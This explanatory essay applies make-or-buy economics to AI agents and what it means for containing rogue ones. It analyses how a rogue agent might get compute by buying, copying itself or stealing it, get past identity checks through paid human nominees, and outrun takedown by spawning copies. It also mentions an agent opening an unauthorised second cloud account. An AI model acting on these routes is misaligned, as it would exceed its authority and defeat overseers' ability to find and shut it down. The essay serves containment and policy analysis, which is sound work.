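# Make-or-buy choices of an autonomous AI and what they mean for containment

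## What is a make-or-buy choice for an AI?

A make-or-buy choice is a decision between producing something oneself and getting it from someone else. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s to explain why companies run some activities in-house and contract out the rest. The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools so that they can carry out many steps towards a goal. An agent uses computing power, software and sometimes human labour. The source of these matters for safety, because whoever supplies an AI may be able to notice it and cut it off.

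Suppose an agent needs a server to run on, a program that tracks deliveries, and a parcel collected from a post office. It could write the program itself, subscribe to a commercial one, or copy one without a licence. It could rent the server from a cloud company, or run its work without permission on a machine belonging to its user's employer. An agent usually can't build a server, and the closest it can get is to fit the work onto the machine it already runs on. Collecting the parcel without help is even harder, though an agent that controls a delivery robot might manage it. Any other agent has to pay somebody, or misuse an account it holds for other purposes to send a courier at its user's expense.

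AI agents can already pay people to run errands through the website RentAHuman, which lists collecting a package as an example. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once the person has done the work. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people have signed up, but sign-ups are a poor measure of work done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to pick up a package in San Francisco that drew 30 applicants but was still undone after two days, when the site had roughly 70 agents connected to it. Even when many people are willing to do a job, hiring through a market can involve difficulties beyond the price, such as delay.

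An AI *makes* an input when it produces the input itself, for example by writing its own software or running another copy of itself. It *buys* an input when it obtains it from another party by voluntary exchange. It *takes* an input when it uses it without the owner's permission, whether by theft or by misusing access it already has. An AI can also combine these routes. An agent that rents a server with a stolen credit card has taken the money but bought the use of the server, so the cloud company still has a customer it can investigate.

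### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist at all if prices coordinate production so well. Economists of his day described an economy directed entirely by prices, in which workers and machines move to whichever use earns more. Inside a company, however, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it.

His answer was that there is "a cost of using the price mechanism". Somebody has to find out the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts are also difficult because the buyer can't foresee exactly what it will want done a year from now. One solution, which is roughly what employment is, is to agree on a wage and the limits of the job and leave the details to the buyer's later instructions. Economists now speak of *transaction costs*, the costs of using a market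 beyond the price: finding a supplier, agreeing terms, proving identity, checking delivery and enforcing the deal.

Directing work inside a firm has costs too, or one giant firm would produce everything. Coase thought that as a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and organise each extra activity less well. A firm should therefore expand until handling one more transaction inside costs as much as handling it on the market or in another firm.

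That explains why both firms and markets exist, but not which activities belong in each. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on this problem, argued that the answer depends on the attributes of the transaction. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, a study of how AI changes companies' software purchases, lists the usual three. *Asset specificity* is how much value an investment loses outside one particular trading relationship. It is high for a program built around one company's records and almost zero for a standard rented server. *Uncertainty* is how hard it is to specify in advance what the supplier must do and to monitor whether it has done so. *Frequency* is how often the transaction recurs.

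The list varies a little. Williamson's prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), names complexity and disturbances alongside asset specificity and leaves out frequency. The theory still predicts that buyers will get generic things on the market, where they can easily switch suppliers. They will bring specialised things in-house, because once a buyer and a supplier have both sunk money into a relationship, either can exploit the other when circumstances change. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, all on organisations run by people, and described the results as broadly supportive.

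### What carries over to an AI

The comparison of costs applies well to an AI, since it doesn't require the buyer to be human, but the sizes of the costs change for both making and buying. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, which favours buying. *The Headless Firm* (2026) concludes from the same reasoning that firms will be smaller, though they will keep much of their work in-house where specialised systems are costly to replace.

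But an agent that can negotiate with little effort can also write code with little effort, which favours making. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) also observe that the usual limits on the growth of firms seem to come from human traits. People communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and mostly dislike work. Artificial agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, and their designers can at least try to train them not to shirk. If that holds up, Coase's limit on the size of a firm is looser for an organisation made of AIs. We can't tell from theory alone whether these advantages of making outweigh the easier negotiation that favours buying.

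The older literature has no good parallel for copying. A company that wants another worker has to find and pay one, whereas an agent with access to its own model, or to the files that define it, can start another instance of itself. Hadfield and Koh discuss a theoretical model of an economy, by Ely and Szentes, in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. When buyers can't reliably tell well-behaved machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster-multiplying kind spreads until the economy consists of AI making AI and people consume nothing. This result describes a stylised economy and isn't a forecast, but it shows how unusual an input becomes when it can produce more of itself.

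An AI agent that copies itself instead of hiring a worker still needs a computer to run the copy on. It must buy that computing power, take it, or find it on machines it already controls. Klotz makes a related point about companies that build their own software with AI. They own the code but still depend on an outside supplier for the AI that wrote it and maintains it. Self-production therefore often moves the purchase to an earlier stage instead of removing it, and where the purchase ends up matters to anyone hoping to monitor what an AI buys.

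An agent's legal status also affects Coase's comparison. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that current agents have no independent legal identity and can't hold assets or receive payments directly. Hadfield and Koh add that the registration systems that make people and companies recognisable to courts and trading partners don't yet exist for AI agents. In Williamson's account, most business partners settle disputes privately, but knowing they could go to court limits how far either side can push. An agent without legal standing lacks this protection because it can't sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing.

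Xu's statement needs a qualification. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that anyone who has the keys stored in a cryptographic wallet can spend the digital money those keys control, whatever their legal status. An agent can therefore control funds that it doesn't legally own. Lack of legal identity makes many purchases harder for an AI, and some impossible, but doesn't exclude it from markets altogether.

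The last difference applies only to some agents. Honest traders usually gain from being known. Hadfield and Koh explain that when records of past conduct exist, future partners can avoid or punish cheats, so strangers can risk dealing with each other. But for an agent that its overseers would shut down if they found it, every such record is a danger. The risk of being noticed is therefore a drawback of buying, possibly the largest one. Coase was explaining how lawful businesses organise production, and such businesses operate openly, so he had no reason to include this risk. He also had little reason to consider theft alongside making and buying, but it is an option for an AI that ignores property rights.

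### Three kinds of buyer

Much confusion comes from treating every AI that spends money as the same sort of customer.

Most AI agents that buy things are buying for a user. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports on consumers who say the technology simplifies their lives and saves them money, and JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or for a developer who connected it. Existing institutions mostly still work in these cases, because the agent acts under somebody's name and uses somebody's payment card. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that AI makes it much cheaper to assemble work from outside suppliers, but that responsibility for the result is often harder to move, because an accountable organisation has to keep control of any evidence, review or signature the output needs. A supplier with a complaint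 can find that organisation.

An agent may also exceed the authority its user gave it. For example, a company might tell its agent to finish an analysis by Friday, and the agent might open a second cloud account on the company card to meet the deadline. The company exists and can pay, but it never agreed to the second account. Hadfield and Koh explain that, under the conventional rules, a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) is liable for what the agent does within its actual or apparent authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" makes it hard to tell where that authority ends. The supplier may also be unable to tell whether the agent is overreaching, because an obedient agent may present the same account and card.

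A *rogue agent* acts outside the authority of any person or organisation responsible for it, so no responsible party receives its bills. Qu and colleagues give the fullest description of how one might support itself. They define a "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources to keep itself running, with no ongoing human participation. A developer might launch such a system deliberately and then stop overseeing it, so it need not have escaped from anyone. Qu and colleagues assume that it keeps pursuing the goal its developer set, but it is a rogue agent once no responsible party has authority over it. They consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but concede that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, partly because it is difficult for one to earn enough to cover its costs.

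The argument about risk concerns rogue agents, but nearly all the commercial experience comes from agents buying for users. These agents have little reason to hide and can openly use their users' identities, so evidence that they can buy things easily is only weak evidence that a rogue agent could.

### What a purchase reveals

*Containment* means keeping an AI's resources and reach within limits set by its overseers, including the ability to shut it down. Qu and colleagues describe one way to lose that ability as a race. If an agent can start new copies on fresh machines at a rate λ_spawn, and its opponents remove working copies at a rate λ_takedown, the lineage persists when

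λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

Each fresh machine has to come from somewhere, which is where make, buy and take return.

The basic link between the economics of this choice and safety is that buying brings in an outsider who may watch and refuse, while making may not. The cloud company that rents out the server may log the account, ask what the server is for, or turn the customer away. The person who collects the parcel sees an address and may wonder about it. If the agent writes the tracking program on a machine it already controls, there may be nobody to notice.

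A *chokepoint* is a supplier or intermediary that many purchases must pass through and that can observe, delay or refuse them. Qu and colleagues also use the word for a single host, or an account requiring proof of identity, on which an agent depends even though it covers its own costs. Shutting down that host or account can disable the agent however much money it has.

The usual tool at a chokepoint is a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, in which a supplier verifies who a customer is before or during service. The usual way to get around it is to use a *nominee*, a person or company that holds an account or signs a contract on behalf of someone else. Shahidi and colleagues mention that people sometimes employ an agent to obscure their own identity in a deal. A nominee reverses these roles by lending a human identity to the machine. The agent gets its server, and the cloud company has a real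 person's passport on file. But the agent usually has to buy the nominee's help, so it avoids the cloud company's scrutiny by dealing with another counterparty, who can also ask questions, keep the money or call the police.

Coase observed that a sales tax applies to a deal between two firms but not to the same activity within one firm, so it tends to make firms larger than they would otherwise be. He doubted that such measures explained why firms exist, but he thought they would affect firm size at the margin. Identity checks on customers work in a similar way. They make buying harder, but don't change how hard it is for an AI to make or steal what it needs. A rogue agent that faces a strict check when it tries to get a server might give up, but it might instead hire a nominee, reduce its work to fit the machines it has, or break into someone else's. Its choice depends on how difficult or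 expensive the alternatives to giving up are, and the check has clearly contained the agent only if it gives up.

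## When would an AI buy instead of make?

Whether an AI would buy something or make it depends partly on how much of it the AI needs. A company with one contract to review will usually hire an outside lawyer, while one with a thousand a year may do better to employ its own. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) express this as a formula in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. They wrote it for companies that need legal services, but it can also apply to buyers that aren't companies.

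Suppose an agent needs q units of some input over a year, for example q translated documents. If each costs p on the market, buying costs qp. If the agent translates them itself, it spends c on each one plus a fixed amount F, which covers setting up and keeping the ability to do the job. Making therefore costs F + qc, and it is the cheaper route when

F + qc < qp.

If p is greater than c, this rearranges to

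q > F/(p − c).

The agent saves p − c on each unit it makes instead of buying, so it must make F/(p − c) units to earn back F. If p is no greater than c, making saves nothing per unit and the agent should always buy.

If making has a fixed cost F of $600 and a unit cost c of $2, and the purchase price p is $5 a unit, then each unit made saves $3 towards the fixed cost, so the threshold is 200 units. An agent that needs 100 units would pay $500 to buy them and $800 to make them. At 300 units, buying costs $1,500 and making costs $1,200.

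AI can change all three numbers, and Zhang and colleagues show that the net effect could favour either making or buying. A fall in F or c favours making, but suppliers use AI too, and a fall in p favours buying. If AI halved F and c in the example and left p alone, the threshold would drop from 200 units to 75. If it halved p as well, the threshold would return to 200. AI therefore favours making only if it helps the agent more than it helps the agent's suppliers.

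Their American data show people and companies responding differently. People who were not prisoners represented themselves in 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. That figure had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Companies hardly changed, with 28.7% of privately employed lawyers working outside the legal-services industry in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. One possible reason is that AI still struggles with long legal jobs. In an October 2026 test, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of its tasks.

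### The cost of proving identity

An AI often has to prove who it is before it can buy anything, or find somebody to do this on its behalf. Zhang and colleagues have no term for this in their make-or-buy model, and a company hiring a law firm hardly needs one. An AI does, so let K be the one-off cost of getting past a supplier's identity check. Buying now costs K + qp, and making wins when

q > (F − K)/(p − c).

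If K is $300 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 200 units to 100. If K is as large as F, making is cheaper from the first unit. A check on buyers therefore also gives an AI more reason to make instead of buy.

In this example, the check causes only agents that need between 100 and 200 units to switch from buying the input to making it. Agents that need more were already making it. Agents that need fewer still buy it, so they are the ones the supplier can examine.

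The agent might also give up, but another part of the same study suggests that this will become less common. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go to court alone, or drop the matter. AI reduces the effort of going to court alone, so some people who would have dropped the matter now pursue it. By the same logic, a check of fixed strength should stop fewer agents as models improve.

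A small real case of K comes from Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026). Amplifying, which sells benchmarks to software vendors, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add features to sample projects without telling it which products to use. When one project needed a login system, the agent wrote its own code rather than use the commercial service Supabase, because Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". (API keys are the passwords programs use to access a service.) The agent couldn't open an account, though the user could presumably have done so in a few minutes.

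A rogue agent also risks being discovered through its purchases. If each unit bought carries a chance r of discovery, and the agent would lose L if discovered, the effective price rises from p to p + rL. With r at one in a thousand and L at $1,000, that adds $1 a unit and lowers the threshold from 100 to 75. An agent that expects its overseers to delete it may set L far higher. Making can also expose the agent, since a machine's owner may notice unexplained work running on it, and in that case only the difference in risk between buying and making matters.

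K also depends on the ways around a check. If a nominee will open an account for $50, K falls to about $50, even if the check looks strict on paper.

### Which inputs an AI would make

The threshold differs for every input. Williamson's three attributes suggest, as a first guess, that an AI should make what is specialised, hard to specify and needed often, and buy what is standard. The other useful idea is *comparative advantage*, which concerns what a producer gives up by spending time on one thing instead of another.

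*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Freedonia is faster at both, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each extra hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and makes everything itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

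An AI's scarce resource is usually computing power rather than time. An agent that writes better than any freelancer should still pay one if it can use its computing power for something more valuable. But the freelancer has to cost less than the computing power the job would use, which is hard to do for routine writing because that computing power is cheap.

Yudkowsky gave the example to show its limits. The arithmetic assumes that both sides' labour continues to exist, and he points out that people sent horses to the glue factory once cars made the horses' work worth less than their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* likewise argues that the theory predicts gains for both sides only under certain conditions, which probably fail when one side is a superintelligence. Comparative advantage helps predict who does which job among parties that trade, but it doesn't show that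 they will trade.

The table applies both ideas to five inputs. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Input | Asset specificity | Uncertainty | Frequency | Who has the comparative advantage | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Low if the agent holds its own model files, high if it depends on one model provider | Low | Constant | Chip makers and cloud companies | Buy or take |
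| Code | High for programs that fit one task, low for standard components | Medium | High | The AI, for small programs | Make, and buy large standard systems |
| Routine cognitive work | Low | Medium | High | The AI, while computing power is cheap | Make, by running more copies |
| Physical work | Low for errands, high for running special equipment | High, because the agent often can't see the result | Occasional | People | Buy or take |
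| Legal identity | High, because accounts are hard to move to another name | High | Rare to set up, then in constant use | People and companies | Buy from a nominee, or take |

The best evidence is about code. In Amplifying's test, Claude Code running the model Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of 761 choices, against 11% for an older model, Sonnet 4.5, on the same requests. For caching (storing recent results for quick access), the share rose from zero to 57%. The agent mostly replaced products it could rewrite in a small amount of code. Payments also require a relationship with banks, which an agent can't create by writing code, and there it chose Stripe all 21 times. For putting one type of website online, it chose the hosting company Vercel all 15 times.

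The caching result doesn't fit the formula neatly. The agent wrote 16 caches, each with a note naming Redis, a standard caching system, as the eventual replacement, for example once the application ran on more than one machine. So the agent planned to make at small scale and switch to an outside product at large scale, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The mismatch arises because the formula treats c as constant, while a short homemade cache is easy to run on one machine but much harder to coordinate across many.

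Writing a program is also only part of its cost. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compare the costs of bought software (price, integration, administration and lock-in) with those of homemade software (writing, verification, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures). Coding agents may lower the cost of writing software, but the paper leaves open how they affect verification, maintenance and failures. A rogue agent would also have no human expert to catch its mistakes, such as the physicist in the paper who, while supervising a coding agent, found an invalid physical calculation in software that had passed its numerical tests.

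Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. Over the same period, bought software's share of American investment still rose. Companies seem to be switching to building one tool at a time, without yet spending less on software overall.

An agent would buy computing power, by contrast. Making chips requires a factory that costs billions of dollars, so it would be worthwhile only at a volume far above anything a single agent could use. Running another copy of itself to do routine cognitive work just replaces the agent's need for labour with a need for more computing power. An agent without a robot would also have to buy physical work, and if it wanted a robot, it would have to get one from somebody else.

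Legal identity fits Williamson's theory worst. It is specialised, uncertain and in constant use, so he would expect a buyer to bring it in-house. No agent can do that at present, because only governments grant legal identity. An agent that needs a legal identity has to rely on somebody else in the conditions where, according to the theory, reliance is most dangerous.

### Suppliers who can cut an AI off

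Economists call it *hold-up* when one party to a deal exploits another that can't easily leave. Suppose an agent buys 200 units a year at $5 each, and switching suppliers would cost it $400 in set-up work. Its supplier can then raise the price to almost $7 before switching would save the agent money within the year. The switching cost includes a second identity check, so a higher K strengthens the supplier's position.

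Suppliers can also stop serving the agent altogether. If one of the outside AI suppliers that Klotz describes withdraws, a company that relied on it is disrupted until it finds a replacement. But if an agent reaches its own model through a provider, that provider can switch off the agent itself. An agent that holds its own model files avoids this risk because it can move to any server that is powerful enough.

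A rogue agent is open to a cruder kind of hold-up that needs no specialised investment. Anyone who discovers what it is can ask for money to keep quiet. Its nominee is especially well placed to do this because the account is in the nominee's name.

One defence is to make suppliers interchangeable. Fable 5 already does this when it works for ordinary users. In Amplifying's test, about a third of its custom programs named a commercial product that could take over later, and its homemade login system would need only one new file to switch to Supabase. Fable 5 was presumably making it easy for the user to upgrade, but the same habit would make it harder for any single supplier to lock in an agent.

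The other defence is a second supplier, but this means incurring K again and dealing with another party who might notice something, which makes it harder for the agent to stay hidden. Identity checks therefore push some agents towards making and discourage those that still buy from keeping a backup, which leaves these buyers more exposed to a supplier that decides to cut them off. The threshold formula leaves out this second effect.

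### Cheaper markets or larger organisations

The threshold also depends on how AI changes markets and organisations in general, and here two forces work against each other.

Shahidi and colleagues titled their chapter after the "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents lower transaction costs so much that people and companies buy much more of what they need instead of making it. People negotiate one deal at a time and get tired. An agent is limited by computing power instead of time, so it can bargain with many sellers at once and start very early. In their example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 to rent a house for summer 2027.

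More capable agents also seem to get better prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings on their behalf without human intervention. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. In the formula, p falls as the buyer becomes more capable.

If market access becomes cheap, however, platforms may restrict it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to flood employers with job applications and platforms with posts, because each one costs almost nothing to send. Platforms could then charge for posts or require a login or proof that the user is a unique human. They also expect AI to make identity cheaper to verify, but that mostly helps agents with an identifiable person behind them. K could therefore rise for anonymous agents while it falls for everyone else. Their chapter deals with agents that act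 for users and leaves superintelligence aside, so it is weak evidence about how cheaply a rogue agent could use a market.

The second force favours large organisations. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the organisation copies each improvement to all of them. A company staffed by people has to teach each new employee separately. Skills may also carry over between industries, so an organisation that is good at one kind of work could expand into others. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which the cost of holding many different capabilities in one organisation gradually falls, and an economy of specialised firms changes quite suddenly into one with a few very large firms.

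Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a flaw that one human employee would have had alone can appear in thousands of agents on the same day. *The Headless Firm* gives another reason for staying small. In fields where knowledge changes quickly, an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. The paper accepts that AI also makes large organisations easier to run, and says that the outcome depends on which of the two costs falls further.

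Both forces look weaker for a rogue agent than for a company. Copying requires only computing power and the model files, but learning from shared experience may require retraining, which takes far more. The agent also can't use markets as easily as a company that buys under its own name. But it can copy itself without asking anybody, so it would probably do cognitive work itself rather than buy it.

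### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-sufficiency

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued since the 1990s about whether an advanced AI would keep depending on the rest of the economy or could develop largely alone.

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, claimed that "futurists tend to expect an unrealistic degree of autarky", meaning self-sufficiency. He thought they make this error because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, so people still picture the future as a collection of such tribes. But worldwide specialisation made people rich, and smaller regions grew more slowly when they were isolated. His examples of the error include space colonies, factories that can build anything, and a "local singularity", in which one small group improves its technology so quickly that it overtakes everybody else. For that to happen, progress in one field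 would have to depend only on that field, and he saw no technology in history that had developed this way.

Hanson argued that self-sufficiency wouldn't be worth the cost, not that it was impossible, because small isolated groups become more capable over time but small connected groups do too and stay ahead. The threshold formula helps explain why. An agent pays the fixed cost F once for each different input it makes, so making a thousand inputs with a fixed cost of $600 each would require spending $600,000 before it produces anything.

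Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, agreed with much of this as a description of the present. Somebody who writes better software still has to get chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and can't improve either. He disagreed about what happens when a group starts making those inputs itself. A group can compound only the improvements it makes for itself, so every stage of production it takes over gives it more to compound. His main example was a nanotechnology factory that could build its own parts from raw materials and its own solar cells for power. He wrote that such a factory "swallows its own supply chain" and that its owner could pull ahead of the rest of the world.

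He also saw that self-sufficiency comes in degrees. A machine might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". This matters for containment because a supplier of the last 1% can stop the whole process.

Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view of how small a group could carry out a sudden takeover. In a 1999 mailing-list reply to *Dreams of Autarky*, he expected that it would take at least a small country or a very large laboratory, unless AI had already half-automated design work. By 2008 he was describing races in which a one-day lead by a single team could be decisive. In the comments under the later essay, he said that AIs might trade with one another and leave people out, so an AI's dependence on trade would not by itself protect people.

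Hanson has stayed sceptical. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team's AI outdoes the rest of the world at "key tasks of theft or innovation". *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) repeats his doubts about an AI that suddenly finds a far faster way to improve itself.

Part of Hanson's 1999 argument has not held up. He thought it unlikely that anybody would soon build a single piece of software with broad common-sense knowledge, except by copying a human brain, and companies now sell such software by subscription. But the way they built it supports him, because they needed text written by millions of people and chips from a global supply chain. Yudkowsky seems right about software, since agents increasingly write code they used to import. He may yet be right about chips, but nobody has a factory that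 can replace its own supply chain. Until somebody does, an agent that develops "alone" still has to rent or steal computers.

### Does an AI minimise cost?

Everything so far assumes that an AI chooses the cheapest option. Thompson (2025) states this assumption explicitly in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, writing that an acquisitive AI "will rationally choose the least-cost means of resource acquisition". That may be reasonable for a superintelligence, but the evidence from existing models is mixed.

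Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, and others that cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. The best model scored only 33% better than guessing on one 2024 test of economic reasoning, but models have improved so much since that the score shows little about current ones. Hadfield and Koh also raise a more lasting problem. Nobody can be sure what a trained model is optimising, so it might be careful about costs but count the wrong ones.

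Coding agents provide a more direct test because they constantly choose between making and buying. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, count importing an outside library, a package of ready-made code, as buying. Most libraries are free, but each one brings licence terms, possible security holes and upkeep. Lulla and Zhang cite a study in which eight language models used popular libraries unnecessarily in roughly 45% of cases. They also cite a survey in which Claude Code switched completely from one database tool, Prisma, to another, Drizzle, from one model version to the next. The relative costs of the two tools probably didn't change that fast, so a change in what the model had learned from is the more likely cause.

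Other choices do depend on circumstances. When Amplifying asked for email in a project whose hosting couldn't keep a mail connection open, Fable 5 chose an email company in 86% of cases. In a project on a server that could send its own mail, it wrote the code itself in 60% of cases. Different models agree more about whether to buy than about what to buy. Fable 5 and the related model Opus 4.8 made the same make-or-buy decision 95% of the time but named the same tool only 80% of the time. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents' most common choice was the same in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those 7 it was custom code.

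These agents plausibly economise on interruptions rather than money. The user pays for both the subscription and the computing power, so neither is an obvious cost to the agent. But the agent can't easily get past a step that needs a human, such as opening an account. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent trained this way may try hard to avoid an interruption while giving almost no weight to spending $20 of somebody else's money. If so, K affects its choices more than the dollar figure suggests, and a check that makes the agent wait for a person will push it towards making even when buying would be cheaper for everyone.

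Instructions might matter more than any of this. Lulla and Zhang plan to have Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build the same five projects with no guidance, with a line telling them to prefer existing libraries, and with a line telling them to prefer custom code. If one line reverses the choice, then an agent working for a user will mostly make or buy according to what the user wrote, and the threshold will predict individual decisions poorly.

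The formula may become more accurate over time for rogue agents that fund themselves, even if they never calculate anything. Agents that habitually overpay for servers will run out of money sooner, so the agents still running after a year will tend to be those that don't overpay. This argument applies only if agents can earn enough to pay for servers.

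## Can AI agents earn enough to pay their own way?

An agent that buys its own servers needs an income, or somebody else's money. Qu and colleagues write the requirement as a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right-hand side adds up its costs over the same period: running the model (inference), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments, and work wasted on failures and retries.

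Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and, according to a LinkedIn post, earned about $200 within a week. That is roughly 10 cents a post, so the agent broke even only if each post cost no more than that to produce. This depends heavily on the price of the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At that price, 10 cents buys 2,500 tokens, enough for only one draft of a post. Qu and colleagues also cite a much cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, which can run for about a dollar an hour. Running it all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else.

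An agent can meet the condition and still run out of money, because the condition concerns averages. Suppose each job costs $90 to attempt and pays $600 one time in six, so the agent makes $10 per attempt on average. If it starts with $900, it can afford ten attempts, and the chance that all ten fail is 16%. The agent therefore needs reserves as well as profitable work, and someone has to supply its initial reserves. The condition also omits K, the cost of getting past an identity check.

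### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues use the break-even condition to mark the second of four levels of independence. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can stop it by ending the process or cancelling its passwords. Nearly all the agents described so far are at this level, however capable they are.

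A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and covers its costs, but a single host or account is still a chokepoint for it.

At Level 3, the agent can rent a new machine, send its keys and memory there, and keep running. Stopping it then requires removing copies faster than it starts them. Money may still be a weak point, depending on who holds it. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can cut them off by withdrawing the funds, but nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, the earliest agents of this kind will often have a human beneficiary whom investigators could look for.

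A Level 4 agent can also change its own code and strategy when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends. It tests each change in isolation, deploys it, and reverses it if results get worse. No single company or authority can then shut the agent down. The main obstacle at present is reliability, because an agent trying to improve itself can break things that used to work, and small early mistakes build up over a long task.

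The levels are cumulative, so the scheme depends on the agent earning enough at Level 2 to cover its costs. An agent that steals its computing power needs to earn much less.

### Freelance work as a test

Freelancing is an obvious source of income for an agent, and the one researchers have measured best. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work, and the professionals priced them at $143,991 in total.

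An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Many failures were basic. Agents submitted corrupted files, an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

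The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached about 16% by July 2026. Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the increase came from the new test setup rather than better models. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when the job needed one. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

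Published sources give Fable 5's score as either 16.1% or 15.8%. The higher figure, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also gives, comes from an incomplete test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

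The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (29 July 2026) and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both give Fable 5 a success rate of 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240 projects. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators later finished evaluating the remaining projects and Fable 5 passed three of them.

Newer models have since overtaken it. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has therefore risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

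Models did less well in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which six models attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two results are compatible, because a model can satisfy many one-off clients and still fall short of what an employer wants from its staff. The clients' standard is more relevant to whether an agent can pay its server bill.

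### From projects to dollars

The 240 projects cost $600 each on average, so an agent that succeeds 16% of the time can expect to earn about $96 per attempt, before expenses. (Mazeika and colleagues state a mean of $632.60, which doesn't match their total.)

Fable 5's expected revenue may not cover its costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full $150 every time, it would lose $54 per attempt on average, and it would need a 25% success rate to break even. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set a limit that most projects wouldn't reach. At Fable 5.2's success rate, expected revenue rises to $248, well above $150, but Fable 5.2 may cost more or less than $150 per project to run. O'Shei reports that it averaged $26.54 per task on a different set of tests, but those tasks took it 45 minutes on average, and a freelance project can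 take much longer.

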